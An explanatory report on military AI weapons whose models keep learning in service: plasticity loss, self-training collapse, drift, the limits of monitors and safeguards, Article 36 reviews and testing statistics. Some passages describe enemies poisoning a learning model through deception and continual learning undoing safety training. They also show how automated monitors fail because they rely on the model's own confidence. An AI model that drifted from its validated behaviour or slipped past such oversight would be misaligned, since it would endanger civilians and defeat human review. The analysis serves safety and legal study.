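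This differs from forgetting, because the tests covered only the task the network had just learned. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues added five new classes at a time to a network's training data and kept all the old ones. Once the data included all 100 classes, the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on the same images.

They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. Even when the floor never changed, the robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed every time. Many of the network's units had become inactive, which left fewer to learn with.

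Their remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets the least-used units to random starting values. In the 100-class experiment, it replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates and completely removed the loss of learning ability. On the two-object tasks, it kept the network learning well for at least 5,000 tasks. But it doesn't stop a network from learning something false, and the networks in these experiments had correct labels or rewards throughout.

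Dohare and colleagues note that the loss may not occur over only a few tasks. It is therefore unlikely to matter for a munition that flies once, but it could matter for a ship's defences that keep learning for years.

### Models that train on their own guesses

Self-training can fail much sooner. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, studied a common method that uses two copies of a model. The "student" trains to match the outputs of the "teacher" on altered versions of the same images. The teacher's parameters then move slightly towards the student's:

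teacher ← 0.999 · teacher + 0.001 · student.

The slow average is supposed to keep the teacher reliable. They tested this on pictures of 1,000 kinds of object, distorted by effects such as noise and blur, and then repeated the same sequence 20 times. They also ran a longer test in which the distortions kept changing. For one simple version of the method, the average accuracies were:

| | One pass | 20 passes | Longer test |
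|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Teacher that follows the student | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Fixed teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |

Self-training looked like a clear success after one pass, but over 20 passes it did less than half as well as leaving the model alone. This is because the teacher gradually absorbs the student's mistakes, then trains the student on them as if they were correct. After n updates, the original model's share of the teacher is 0.999^n, which is 37% after 1,000 updates but less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from the student.

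Keeping the teacher fixed breaks this loop but limits how far the student can adapt. One of the more elaborate methods averaged 52.8% accuracy over 20 passes with a moving teacher and only 35.4% with a fixed one. With small batches of images, a student with a fixed teacher was sometimes no more accurate than the original model.

A test also has to be long enough to reveal the problem. In one comparison, a teacher model that changed very slowly did better than a fixed one over 20 passes but much worse over 100. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in three methods over 256 batches of images. An entropy-minimising method became more accurate on one kind of noise, rising from 74% on the first encounter to 76% on the second. This doesn't contradict Sójka and colleagues, whose models also did well at first. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026),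 a survey, calls the accumulation of errors the "core difficulty" for AI agents that work over long periods.

Another remedy is to return the model to its original parameters from time to time. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, explain that a collapsing model gives nearly every image one of a few labels. Resetting it on a fixed schedule prevents this but erases anything useful it has learned, and the reset may come too early or too late. Their software instead resets the model when its outputs concentrate unusually heavily on a few labels. It resets the layers nearest the output first, because the damage tends to begin there, and tries to restore the most useful changes that the reset erased.

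On the paper's hardest test, a standard network scored 1.3% without adaptation. It scored 12.5% with one of the best existing adaptation methods, 15.4% when scheduled resets were added, and 22.2% with the paper's selective resets. A different type of network reached 28.1%. These are large improvements, but even the best version was wrong more than 70% of the time.

The reset rule can also reset a model that isn't collapsing, because the scene really does contain mostly one kind of object. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm in their tests and could even help. But a drone following a convoy may film only trucks for several minutes, and Sójka and colleagues found that grouping similar images together made self-training less accurate, even with a fixed teacher.

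### Why war makes this harder

A weapon that learns from strike records may receive false labels for the objects it misidentifies. Suppose it fires at 100 vehicles it has labelled as tanks, and ten of them are buses. If nobody investigates and staff record all 100 as tanks, 90% of the labels are correct, but every bus is mislabelled. Training on these records would make the weapon more likely to fire at buses, which would produce more false labels. Vehicles that the weapon ignores leave no strike record, so it would not learn from the tanks it missed.

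The enemy also has some influence over what the weapon sees. Deception can make a fixed model give a wrong output, but it does not change the model. If the model is learning, deception can also change its parameters, and the effect may last after the enemy has left. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, write that classifiers that detect cyberattacks become easier to manipulate as they become more adaptable. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that continual learning could make a safe model unsafe, either through deliberately corrupted data or by accidentally undoing its safety training.

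Weapons that leave the factory with identical models would also drift apart. Each update depends on what a weapon sees and on the updates it has already made, so two copies start to differ as soon as they see different things. As a simple model, suppose chance differences between images move one parameter up or down by about s in each update. After n updates, the typical gap between two copies is

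s · √(2n).

If one weapon operates over farmland and the other over a city, the two places may also pull the parameter in different directions. If this adds d to the gap in every update, the gap grows by

d · n.

After 10,000 updates, chance has produced a gap of about 141s between the copies, and steady differences between places have produced a gap of 10,000d. The steady differences could therefore separate the copies much faster than chance. A gap in the parameters doesn't always change the model's outputs, but someone has to test both copies to find out whether it has.

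Weapons that keep learning in use could need an enormous amount of testing. If each model needs 3,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 0.1%, then 200 weapons whose models have all become different need 600,000 trials, and the results would no longer be valid after the next update. An operator who has learned one drone's typical mistakes could also misjudge another drone.

The weapons could stay identical by sharing their updates, but this requires radio links that the enemy may jam, and a harmful update would spread to the whole fleet. Some variety is useful, since Feldman and colleagues warn that identical models create a single point of failure. But they also note that adapting an existing model changes only a small part of it, so its weaknesses would probably remain. Copies that become different by accident may therefore be harder to test but not much harder to exploit.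 Deliberately building several different models would be a better way to get variety, because testers could examine each one before release.

### Limits, fallbacks and monitors

The simplest safeguard is to restrict what can change. If a weapon can adjust only its firing threshold, in steps of 0.01 from 0.80 to 0.95, it has 16 possible settings, and testers can try them all before release. Ten adjustable parameters with 16 settings each would have about a trillion combinations, too many to try.

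*Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) proposes a less restrictive design for robots and other machines. Most of the model stays frozen, while a separate layer stores new experiences that differ slightly from the training data. The machine can add only experiences that belong to skills it already has. It decides which experiences were successful without an operator's label, using the model's confidence and the similarity of past cases. Because this check depends on the model itself, the machine could still store a confident mistake as a success.

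The US Navy has studied a fuller set of safeguards. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, designed a framework for software that would track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers. It uses several small networks, each with two sets of parameters. The "active" set learns from new data while the "reserved" set stays in place. The active set can replace the reserved one only if

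- a human supervisor approves, unless someone has switched this requirement off
- the new parameters meet the safety and performance standards
- the old parameters fail those standards, or do worse than the new ones when the system is set to maximise performance.

A manager program combines the networks' answers, weighting each by a trust score. A monitor looks for unfamiliar images and low trust scores, and uses a stored test set to check for forgetting. It can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down. Two other components are supposed to predict future conditions and certify that the system will keep meeting its requirements for a certain time.

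Goodman and colleagues tested parts of this framework on small images of handwritten digits, rotating them to imitate a changing environment. A network trained on digits rotated by up to 10° was 100% accurate at 10–20° but only 22% accurate at 90–120°. They then trained the full set of networks on rotations of up to 20° and gradually rotated the incoming digits further. Retraining made no significant difference when the digits changed quickly, but when they changed slowly, retraining that rapidly replaced old data kept accuracy higher for longer. The paper gives steps of 10° for the fast test and 5–20° for the slow one, so it is unclear how much the speeds differed.

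The monitor raised an alarm when the versions with slow or no retraining began to fail. But live images have no labels, so the monitor can't measure accuracy on them and relies on trust scores, which only tended to fall when accuracy did. The retraining also treats the model's confident labels as correct, which is how errors build up in self-training. Goodman and colleagues ran each retraining test only three times and left the prediction and certification components for later work. The experiments support the basic idea of retraining under supervision but provide little evidence that the framework would be safe on a real carrier.

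An alarm can also lead to new testing. Diethe and colleagues propose software that chooses between retraining, keeping the current model and returning to an earlier one, with logs that let engineers trace a decision to its cause. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) suggests certifying autonomous systems in stages. A drone might first get permission to fly only in rural areas by day, then gain or lose permissions as evidence comes in. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes linking every safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that engineers can see which claims a change has undermined. It says the rules for updating such claims still need to be developed.

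The strictest safeguards also remove much of the speed that makes in-service learning attractive. If a person has to approve every new set of parameters after a full test, the process resembles batch retraining, except that the training takes place on the weapon. The safety of a weapon that can replace its parameters without approval depends on automatic checks that may make the same mistakes as the model.

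### Is any weapon known to learn this way?

There appear to be no publicly known cases of a fielded weapon changing its own model during use. Project Maven's algorithms and Ukraine's acoustic network for detecting drones were retrained away from the front, and DARPA's five learning systems operated only in simulators. *White paper* (2026), which discusses moving civilian research into defence, lists extending on-device learning to "defence-representative platforms" as a task for 2027 to 2029. This suggests the technology is still some way from routine military use.

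DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the department's review of autonomous systems. A military could therefore field a weapon that keeps learning in use without the public finding out.

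## When must a changed model be tested and reviewed again?

Before a state uses a new weapon, its lawyers should check that using it would be lawful. This check, called a weapons review, relies on evidence about how the weapon behaves, so a change to the model can undermine the legal approval as well as the test results. States broadly accept that some changes call for a new review, but they have not agreed how large a change has to be, or whether moving an unchanged model to a new place should count.

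### Article 36 and modified weapons

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article sets no procedure or threshold for passing the review, and only a handful of states are publicly known to carry out such reviews. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own review process is older than the treaty.

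Article 36 does not mention modified weapons, but states that conduct reviews generally treat a weapon as new if a modification changes its behaviour in a way that could matter legally. Otherwise a state could get approval for a harmless version and then change it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, applies the same reasoning to software. It says a state must review an autonomous weapon again if a change in its functioning, for example through machine learning, affects how it selects or engages targets. On this view, it makes no difference whether engineers retrained the model or the weapon retrained itself.

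Reviewers have traditionally examined the weapon alone, asking for instance whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and left soldiers to choose lawful targets. If software selects the targets, reviewers also have to judge how well it distinguishes lawful targets from civilian objects. Nobody has settled how well it must do this. An international war crimes tribunal has asked whether attackers had a "reasonable belief" that their target was lawful, and some armed forces demand "reasonable certainty", but neither phrase converts into an error rate. Some lawyers would require a machine to do at least as well as a trained operator. Whether a model meets that standard depends on its surroundings, because it might beat the operator in summer and do worse in snow.

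### Reviewing a weapon that keeps learning

Reviewers of a fixed model consider one set of parameters. If the weapon will learn in service, then on a plain reading, Article 36 requires them to anticipate, before deployment, anything legally important it might learn. They would have to predict what the weapon will encounter, how each encounter will change the model, and whether the changed weapon would still behave lawfully. This is probably impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems.

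Many legal scholars therefore favour repeated reviews after deployment. But these reviews may come too late to serve the purpose of Article 36, which is to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield. If reviewers first examine a learned behaviour a month after the weapon acquired it, the weapon may have been used in combat for that month with behaviour nobody had approved.

Repeated reviews can still satisfy the article if each one looks ahead. Let t_k be the time of review k, A_k the behaviours that this review found lawful, and B(t) the behaviours that the weapon could have learned by time t. The reviews together do their job only if

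B(t) ⊆ A_k for every t from t_k until the next review at t_(k+1).

Each review must therefore cover what the weapon does now and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. The approval expires on a set date, after which the weapon must stop learning or stop operating until somebody reviews it again.

Suppose engineers could guarantee that no single update changes the log-odds of any detection by more than 0.01. The weapon fires at scores of 0.99 or more, and at the last review the highest score for any bus was 0.87. The log-odds of these scores are about 4.60 and 1.90, so the weapon would need at least

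(4.60 − 1.90) / 0.01 = 270 updates

before it could fire at that bus. Reviewers could approve the next 250 with some confidence. If the highest bus score had been 0.98, they could approve only about 70. A weapon that updates once a minute would use those up in little more than an hour.

Such a guarantee is hard to obtain. Engineers can limit how much each update changes the parameters, but in a large network it is difficult to prove how a small change affects the score of every possible image. Reviewers also know the model's scores only for the buses in their test set.

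Reviewers would also need regular access to weapons at the front, and each weapon's copy of the model may have learned something different. One proposal is for weapons to record what they have learned and report when they need a new review. Reviewers would then not have to inspect copies that have barely changed, but a weapon under heavy jamming could not send its report.

### Better aim or new behaviour?

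Some lawyers would exempt certain learned changes from a new review. They distinguish optimisation, in which a weapon gets better at pursuing a fixed goal, from modification, which goes further. In their example, a weapon that has to locate and shoot targets learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle. Its task hasn't changed, so it has only optimised. They add that the learning must not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. If the weapon learned to engage targets closer to civilians than the original review had assumed, it would need a new review, even if it hit more targets that way.

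The fixed goal is little help to reviewers by itself. Training always adjusts parameters towards some measure of success, so a weapon could learn almost anything without changing its goal. For example, a weapon that trains on false strike records may learn to fire at buses even though its goal is still to locate and shoot tanks. Whether a weapon needs a new review therefore depends almost entirely on the condition about risk.

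Even better aim can fail that condition. A shot aimed at a truck's present position will tend to land behind the truck if it misses, on road that the truck has already passed. A shot aimed ahead may land at a junction that the truck has not yet reached. Suppose the weapon's hit rate rises from 60% to 80%, but the share of its misses that land near civilians rises from 5% to 15%. In 100 shots, the number of misses near civilians goes from

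40 × 0.05 = 2 to 20 × 0.15 = 3.

The weapon has become more accurate and also more dangerous to civilians.

Someone would have to measure this before deciding to skip a review, and such measurements are much of the work of a review. The distinction saves effort mainly when engineers can turn the condition into a rule that learning cannot alter, such as a ban on firing outside a mapped area. A ban on firing within 200 metres of civilians works only if the weapon can recognise civilians, so the part of the model that recognises them would have to stay fixed too.

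### The same model in a new place

On a literal reading of Article 36, moving a fixed model from farmland to a city requires no new review because the weapon has not changed. This makes sense for most weapons, since a rifle is as lawful in a desert as in a forest. But a learned model's ability to distinguish targets is part of what the reviewers approved, and that ability may decline in the new setting. In an earlier example, the share of alarms that were false rose to five in six when civilians returned to a district, although the software had not changed. An update that caused the same decline would clearly call for a new review.

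Article 36 leaves some room for a broader reading because it covers new methods of warfare as well as new weapons. If commanders use a model built for counting trucks to choose strikes, a state could treat that as a new method. The ICRC also holds that reviewers must be satisfied that a weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances and manner of use. If they expected it to be used in European farmland, their approval is little evidence that it would be lawful in a tropical city.

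A broader reading would be hard to apply because soldiers' surroundings change every day. If every change, such as a snowfall, required a new legal review, no army could use a learned model. The law of war also gives commanders their own duty to take precautions before each attack. In the ICRC's view, anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must ensure that every strike it might make will be lawful, throughout the area and period of its operation. They must allow for foreseeable changes in that time, and the ICRC warns that a changed environment can invalidate the legal judgements they made at activation. But a commander can't meet this duty without knowing how well the model works in the new environment, which requires testing.

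A state could reasonably require new tests when a weapon is used outside the conditions its legal review assumed, and a new review only if those tests show a higher error rate than the first review assumed. Reviewers would need to record both the conditions and the error rate when they approve the weapon. If they assumed that fewer than 2% of engagements would be wrongful, testers would need about 150 independent trials in the new place, with no wrongful engagement, to confirm this with 95% confidence. That is a lot of work for one unit but feasible for an army that plans to fight there for months.

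### What the current rules require

The American directive on autonomous weapons comes closest to covering a change in a weapon's environment. Its 2023 version requires further testing when a system's operating state changes, and mentions machine learning as a possible cause. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A modified version of an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the original's.

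At the UN, a group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. These are its provisions on changed weapons, beside the other rules:

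| | Software update | In-service learning | New use or surroundings, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, as reviewing states generally read it | New review if the change could matter legally | No exception for weapons that change themselves | Unclear |
| US directive (2023) | New tests, and new approval if the difference is substantial | New tests when the operating state changes | New approval for a modified weapon if missions, environments or targets differ substantially |
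| ICRC | New review if target selection or engagement changes | New review, and a ban if nobody can sufficiently predict the effects | User must judge all possible strikes in advance |
| GGE on LAWS | Review if the impact on targeting or effects is significant | Same, and the weapon should not significantly change its mission parameters without a person | Use prohibited if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited |

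Both the UN draft and the ICRC's position paper leave out software that only advises people. Neither would therefore cover an analyst's use of Project Maven to find possible targets, even if the model had just changed and its errors affected which targets people struck.

If a weapon keeps learning in service, the timing of a new review depends largely on when an attack begins. The ICRC thinks an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, but acknowledges that others disagree. On that view, a weapon that updates its model between missions could go through a new review before its next attack. If it updates the model in flight, it changes during an attack that has already started, and the user may be unable to foresee when or how it will apply force. The ICRC argues that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, which would already make them unlawful. It wants a treaty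 that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

A requirement to explain a weapon's effects would, if read strictly, also rule out many fixed models, because nobody can fully explain how a large network reaches its outputs. A looser reading might allow a weapon that keeps learning if it has a good test record. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would give measured performance priority over explanations, since researchers have no standard way of judging how well a complex model can be explained. Their approach suits fixed models better, because a learning weapon's parameters may have changed since it was tested.

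The UN draft's provision on "mission parameters" also has a gap, because the draft does not define the term. If the term means the type of target, the area and the duration, a weapon's learning could change what it strikes without changing the mission parameters. For example, a weapon limited to striking tanks in a certain valley for two hours could change which vehicles it classifies as tanks. The draft's separate provision on modifications would cover this change because it affects target identification. But that provision says only that states "should" ensure a review, and it does not say whether the review must come before the weapon's next strike.

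The draft changed before the group finished its work. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a new version in June 2026, a draft final report in July and a revision on 3 September. The December draft had called for testing that included realistic simulations. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July version as requiring tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". Testing in variable environments would better reveal distribution shift, if testers choose environments where the model might fail.

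The July version also omitted an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC wants the restriction restored, and gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use before the weapon strikes. This is concept shift, because the bus looks the same throughout but its correct label changes twice. The restriction would remove many such cases, though a tank could still be captured and used by the other side without any change in its appearance.

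The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript (2026). States still disagreed about the report's purpose. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that delegations at the March session emphasised the urgent need for strong international rules. According to another UN transcript, however, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law, and that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

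States then had to decide at the convention's review conference in November what to do with the text. American and Russian opposition kept the conference from agreeing on a mandate for a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". For now, the obligation to review a changed weapon comes from existing law and each country's own rules.

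Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the UK's 2024 guidance on military AI, JSP 936, provides a stronger foundation than the American directive. They say it proposes certification, third-party audits and bans on delegating certain decisions to machines. But they also say it is not a binding regulatory framework and does not settle how to validate a model that keeps adapting. The proposed certification and audits could catch a bad software update, but the guidance offers much less help with models that learn while in service.

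Ukraine, which retrains its models unusually quickly, has no official framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. However, its defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. This check limits the harm a bad update can do, so long as the person can recognise the target independently.

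### How much change is "substantial"?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise the American directive for not defining which model updates are "substantial" enough to require revalidation. The directive also doesn't specify how often the military should re-evaluate models that it retrains or that keep learning. The researchers report that critics, including some in the defence industry, fear that these gaps may let weapons enter service without a rigorous review.

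Defenders of the directive see AI weapons as an extension of earlier automation and think existing safeguards, such as testing, operator training and robust design, are sufficient. They can point out that it would be hard to define precisely which changes require new testing and review. Counting changed parameters would not work, for example. If engineers swap two units within a network layer, along with all their connections, many parameters change but every output stays the same. Lowering the firing threshold from 0.99 to 0.50 changes only one number but could make the weapon far more dangerous.

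Counting changed outputs is better, but it doesn't show how serious the changes are. In the earlier comparison of two versions on 10,000 images, the new one corrected 800 mistakes and made 300 new ones, so at least 11% of the outputs changed. If all the corrections concerned types of car and most of the new mistakes were buses labelled as tanks, the new mistakes would matter far more than the corrections. Having an official who understands the weapon decide whether it needs another review may therefore work better than setting a fixed percentage.

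A flexible rule can fail gradually, however. Suppose officials treat any update that changes less than 5% of outputs as minor, and developers release 20 updates that each change 4%. If each update affects a random selection of images, the share of images whose output has changed at least once is

1 − 0.96^20 ≈ 56%.

Some of those outputs may have changed back, but the model could now be very different from the one officials approved, even though no single update triggered a review. Testers can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that was fully reviewed, instead of the one just before it.

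Officials also have an incentive to call an update minor when commanders want it quickly, and outsiders can't easily check their decisions because the Pentagon has declined to discuss which weapons went through its review. The Pentagon could keep the directive's flexibility, which is defensible, and still set minimum conditions that require new tests. These could include a new sensor, a new type of target, or any increase in the share of civilian objects labelled as targets, and officials could still demand more tests.

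Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that states develop shared standards through a voluntary consortium. The standards would include minimum performance under changed conditions and records of failures that appear only after deployment. Each government would test its own weapons, so it would not have to reveal secrets. They prefer a standing consortium to a treaty because it could revise the standards as the technology changes. It would also avoid the consensus requirement that held up the UN talks, but it couldn't bind states that don't join. Members would also have to trust each government's account of its own tests.

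### Fewer testers for more updates

Retesting rules are of little use without people to carry them out. Novak expected most learned models in use to need regular retraining, with planned monitoring and fresh data. Each new version adds to the testers' work. If an army updates one model every month and wants 3,000 independent trials of each version, it needs 36,000 trials a year. Testing the 60 small models in the earlier example at the same rate would take more than two million trials a year.

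Stored images can supply much of this evidence cheaply, but live trials in new conditions cost much more. People still have to decide which trials to run and whether the results are good enough.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors. The office approves test plans for major weapons and reports to Congress on the results, while the armed services run most of the tests themselves. The order therefore left fewer independent people to notice that a service had tested a model in the wrong conditions or had classed a major update as minor. Supporters expected the cuts to save money and deliver weapons faster, and fast delivery is also valuable when an old model has stopped working.

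### Medical devices and aircraft

Civilian regulators must also balance safety against speed. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law also lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the risks. The maker can then release those updates without a new application, as long as they pass the tests and the device keeps its intended use.

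A similar plan could work for weapons whose models are retrained in batches. A military might get advance approval to retrain a tank detector on pictures from new seasons, as long as the camera and types of target stay the same. Each new version would have to pass a fixed regression test and label no more buses as tanks than the previous version. Using the detector with a new sensor or for a new task would still require a full review. The plan would also satisfy the condition for repeated weapons reviews, because reviewers would have approved the permitted changes in advance.

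The comparison with medicine is limited because a hospital can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, and because an enemy, unlike a disease, can study the software to escape detection. A military would need to suspend its plan if the enemy's behaviour moved outside the conditions on which the plan was based.

Aviation regulators have been more cautious about models that learn in operation. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The European regulator's 2024 guidance focuses mainly on models that finish learning before approval and leaves learning in operation for later work.

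American aviation rules for ordinary design changes also rely on words that need interpretation. A change is minor if it has no "appreciable effect" on characteristics such as weight, strength and reliability, and major otherwise. If a change is so extensive that the aircraft needs an almost complete new investigation, the maker must get a new type certificate, the approval for the whole design. These rules suggest that a regulator can work without a numerical definition of "substantial". But an aircraft maker has to satisfy a separate regulator, whereas the Pentagon sets the rules for its weapons, buys them and decides whether an update needs its approval.

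## Should a weapon keep its validated model or keep learning?

Retesting rules apply once a model has changed, but a military also has to decide whether to let it change. If the model stays fixed, its test results still describe it, but they become less relevant as the surroundings and targets change. A model that learns in service may suit present conditions better, but it no longer has the parameters that were tested. Colijn and Podar add that self-adapting weapons may change in ways operators can't monitor.

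A learning model may therefore perform better than a fixed model that has been tested more thoroughly. After a month of fighting, for example, the fixed model might fail in 3% of engagements and the learning model in 1%, but the commander wouldn't know either figure.

### Exploring and exploiting

Decision theorists study a similar choice between exploiting, which means using the option that has worked best so far, and exploring, which means trying another option to learn about it. Suppose a delivery company's usual route gets parcels there on time 60% of the time. A new route is equally likely to be on time 80% or 20% of the time, and ten tries are enough to tell which. With 100 deliveries to make, the usual route gives 60 on time. If the company tries the new route ten times and then keeps the better one, it can expect

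10 × 0.5 + 90 × (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 68.

With only ten deliveries left, experimenting would result in five on-time deliveries instead of six. It is worthwhile only if there are enough later uses to make up for the initial losses.

A weapon with a fixed model exploits what its developers have already learned. A weapon that learns in service can do so without exploring, by updating its model on whatever images it happens to receive. Exploring means doing something that looks worse in order to learn from the result. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025), a paper on mobile networks, notes that this means experimenting on the environment. It warns that letting a complex AI system explore freely may be unsafe, and that current methods need a lot of data.

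Exploring with lethal force also differs from the textbook case in who is harmed. The delivery company suffers from its own late parcels but benefits from what it learns. If a weapon fired at doubtful vehicles to find out which were tanks, it would harm the people inside, who would gain nothing from its later accuracy. Better results later would not make the experiment lawful either because, as the ICRC stresses, every strike has to be lawful in itself.

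A weapon that keeps learning might not learn much. A strike can destroy the evidence of what the vehicle was, and the enemy may change its behaviour before the weapon can use what it learned. The enemy could also mislead the weapon, for instance by setting out decoys so that strikes on them look like successful hits.

A weapon can explore more safely by looking instead of firing, for example by circling a vehicle to see it from another side. But even unusual flying can be unacceptable. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the researcher Josh Wallin recalls that when DARPA moved its dogfighting program from a simulator to a real aircraft, the test pilots switched it off in response to many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers in simulation.

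### How long should testing last?

A model can go out of date while testers are still examining it. Suppose they run 500 independent trials a week and see no failures, but the true failure rate rises by 0.02 percentage points a week as the war changes. All the trials use data from the week when testing began. By the rule of three, n clean trials show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 3/n at that time. The trials take n/500 weeks, during which the rate rises by 0.0002 × n/500. The upper bound on the failure rate at release is therefore

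3/n + 0.0000004n.

After one week of testing, the bound is 0.62%, mostly because only 500 trials have been run. After 20 weeks it is 0.43%, mostly because the data are old. The bound is lowest, at about 0.22%, after about 2,740 trials, or five and a half weeks, when the limited number of trials and the age of the data contribute equally. After that, more testing raises the bound at release.

If the failure rate rises by r a week and testers run m trials a week, using √(3m/r) trials gives the lowest upper bound on the failure rate, which is 2√(3r/m). A military would need to run four times as many trials a week to halve that bound.

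The next table varies the weekly rise. The last column assumes that developers train a new version whenever the previous one enters service, so each version must stay in use while testers examine its successor. The bound just before replacement is then 3/n + 2rn/m, and the best test is about 30% shorter than the one in the table.

| Weekly rise in failure rate | Best length of test | Bound at release | Bound after 26 more weeks, model unchanged | Highest bound with continuous batch retraining |
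|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 points | 17 weeks | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 0.02 points | 5.5 weeks | 0.22% | 0.74% | 0.31% |
| 0.2 points | 1.7 weeks | 0.69% | 5.9% | 0.98% |
| 2 points | 4 days | 2.2% | 54% | 3.1% |

If conditions change slowly, a military loses little by leaving the model unchanged, and it avoids the new mistakes that retraining can introduce. When the change is 0.2 points a week, retraining keeps the upper bound on the weapon's failure rate below 1%, compared with nearly 6% without retraining. At 2 points a week, the military can't show that the weapon fails less than 1% of the time, whether or not it retrains the model.

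These figures rest on the generous assumptions that training takes no time, that each new version fits current conditions as well as the old one once did, and that the failure rate rises steadily. In war, a new decoy could raise that rate overnight. Nobody would know the weekly rise in advance, but the military could estimate it by testing old models on newer data. The figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because testers could use fresh data every week. The average trial would then be only half as out of date, and the lowest bound for a rise of 0.02 points would fall from 0.22% to about 0.15%.

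### When could learning in service win?

Learning in service could help most when conditions change quickly. If it reliably cancelled nine-tenths of a weekly rise of 2 points, the 0.2-point row would apply, and with regular retesting the highest bound would fall from 3.1% to 0.98%. But if the model also learned mistakes, the failure rate could rise faster than it would without learning.

To rely on that benefit, testers would need evidence about the learning process as well as the starting model. They could give a copy of the model realistic data, let it learn for as long as it would between reviews, and test the result. About 300 independent runs without a dangerous result would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs end in one. If checking each resulting model took 3,000 trials, the 300 runs would require 900,000 trials, which would take about 35 years at 500 trials a week.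 Simulators could run the trials much faster, but the results would be reliable only to the extent that the simulated enemy behaved like the real one.

A less demanding test would take a single trial from each of 3,000 runs. If none failed, the average failure rate across all runs would be below 0.1%, again with 95% confidence. However, the average could be that low even if one run in 2,000 produced a model that always failed, because such models would add only 0.05 percentage points to it.

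In the rotated-digit tests by Goodman and colleagues, retraining the model during use helped only when the images changed slowly. Experimental evidence is limited, but it suggests that learning in service may fail when conditions change quickly, which is when a military would most want it.

### Fixed models in narrow conditions

Cody and colleagues recommend designing and operating systems so that conditions vary only by an acceptable amount, instead of building ever more adaptive learners. In the table, this means moving to a row with a smaller weekly rise. The argument is especially strong in defence, where data from a new mission are scarce.

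According to the ICRC, militaries already use most autonomous weapons roughly this way. The targets are typically missiles, radars or warships, civilians are usually absent, and a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Many are also fixed in place. A ship's defence system that fires only at objects approaching at missile speed would gain little from learning to recognise new types of ground vehicle.

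The main objection is that the enemy partly controls the conditions. An army can stop using a weapon when conditions move outside the weapon's limits, but then loses it just as the enemy adapts. Its troops might use artillery instead, which could be worse for nearby civilians.

Narrow limits are also hard to maintain. The ICRC sees militaries moving towards using these weapons against more types of target and in more situations. A limit provides little protection if a commander can waive it whenever the weapon would be useful.

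### Rapid batch retraining

Batch retraining lets a military respond to the enemy and still gives testers a finished model to examine. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* argues that AI-enabled systems need regular updates because military data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately deceptive. Retraining can also restore much of a model's lost accuracy. In Cody and colleagues' actuator experiment, adapting the fault detector to the rebuilt machine raised its accuracy from near chance to almost 90%.

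This approach's weakness is the time each step before release takes. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes the US Army's centralised legal reviews as a single point of failure that "cannot possibly keep pace" with changes soldiers make at the front. If the failure rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, a four-week wait for review adds 0.8 points, which is more than the entire 0.69% bound at release.

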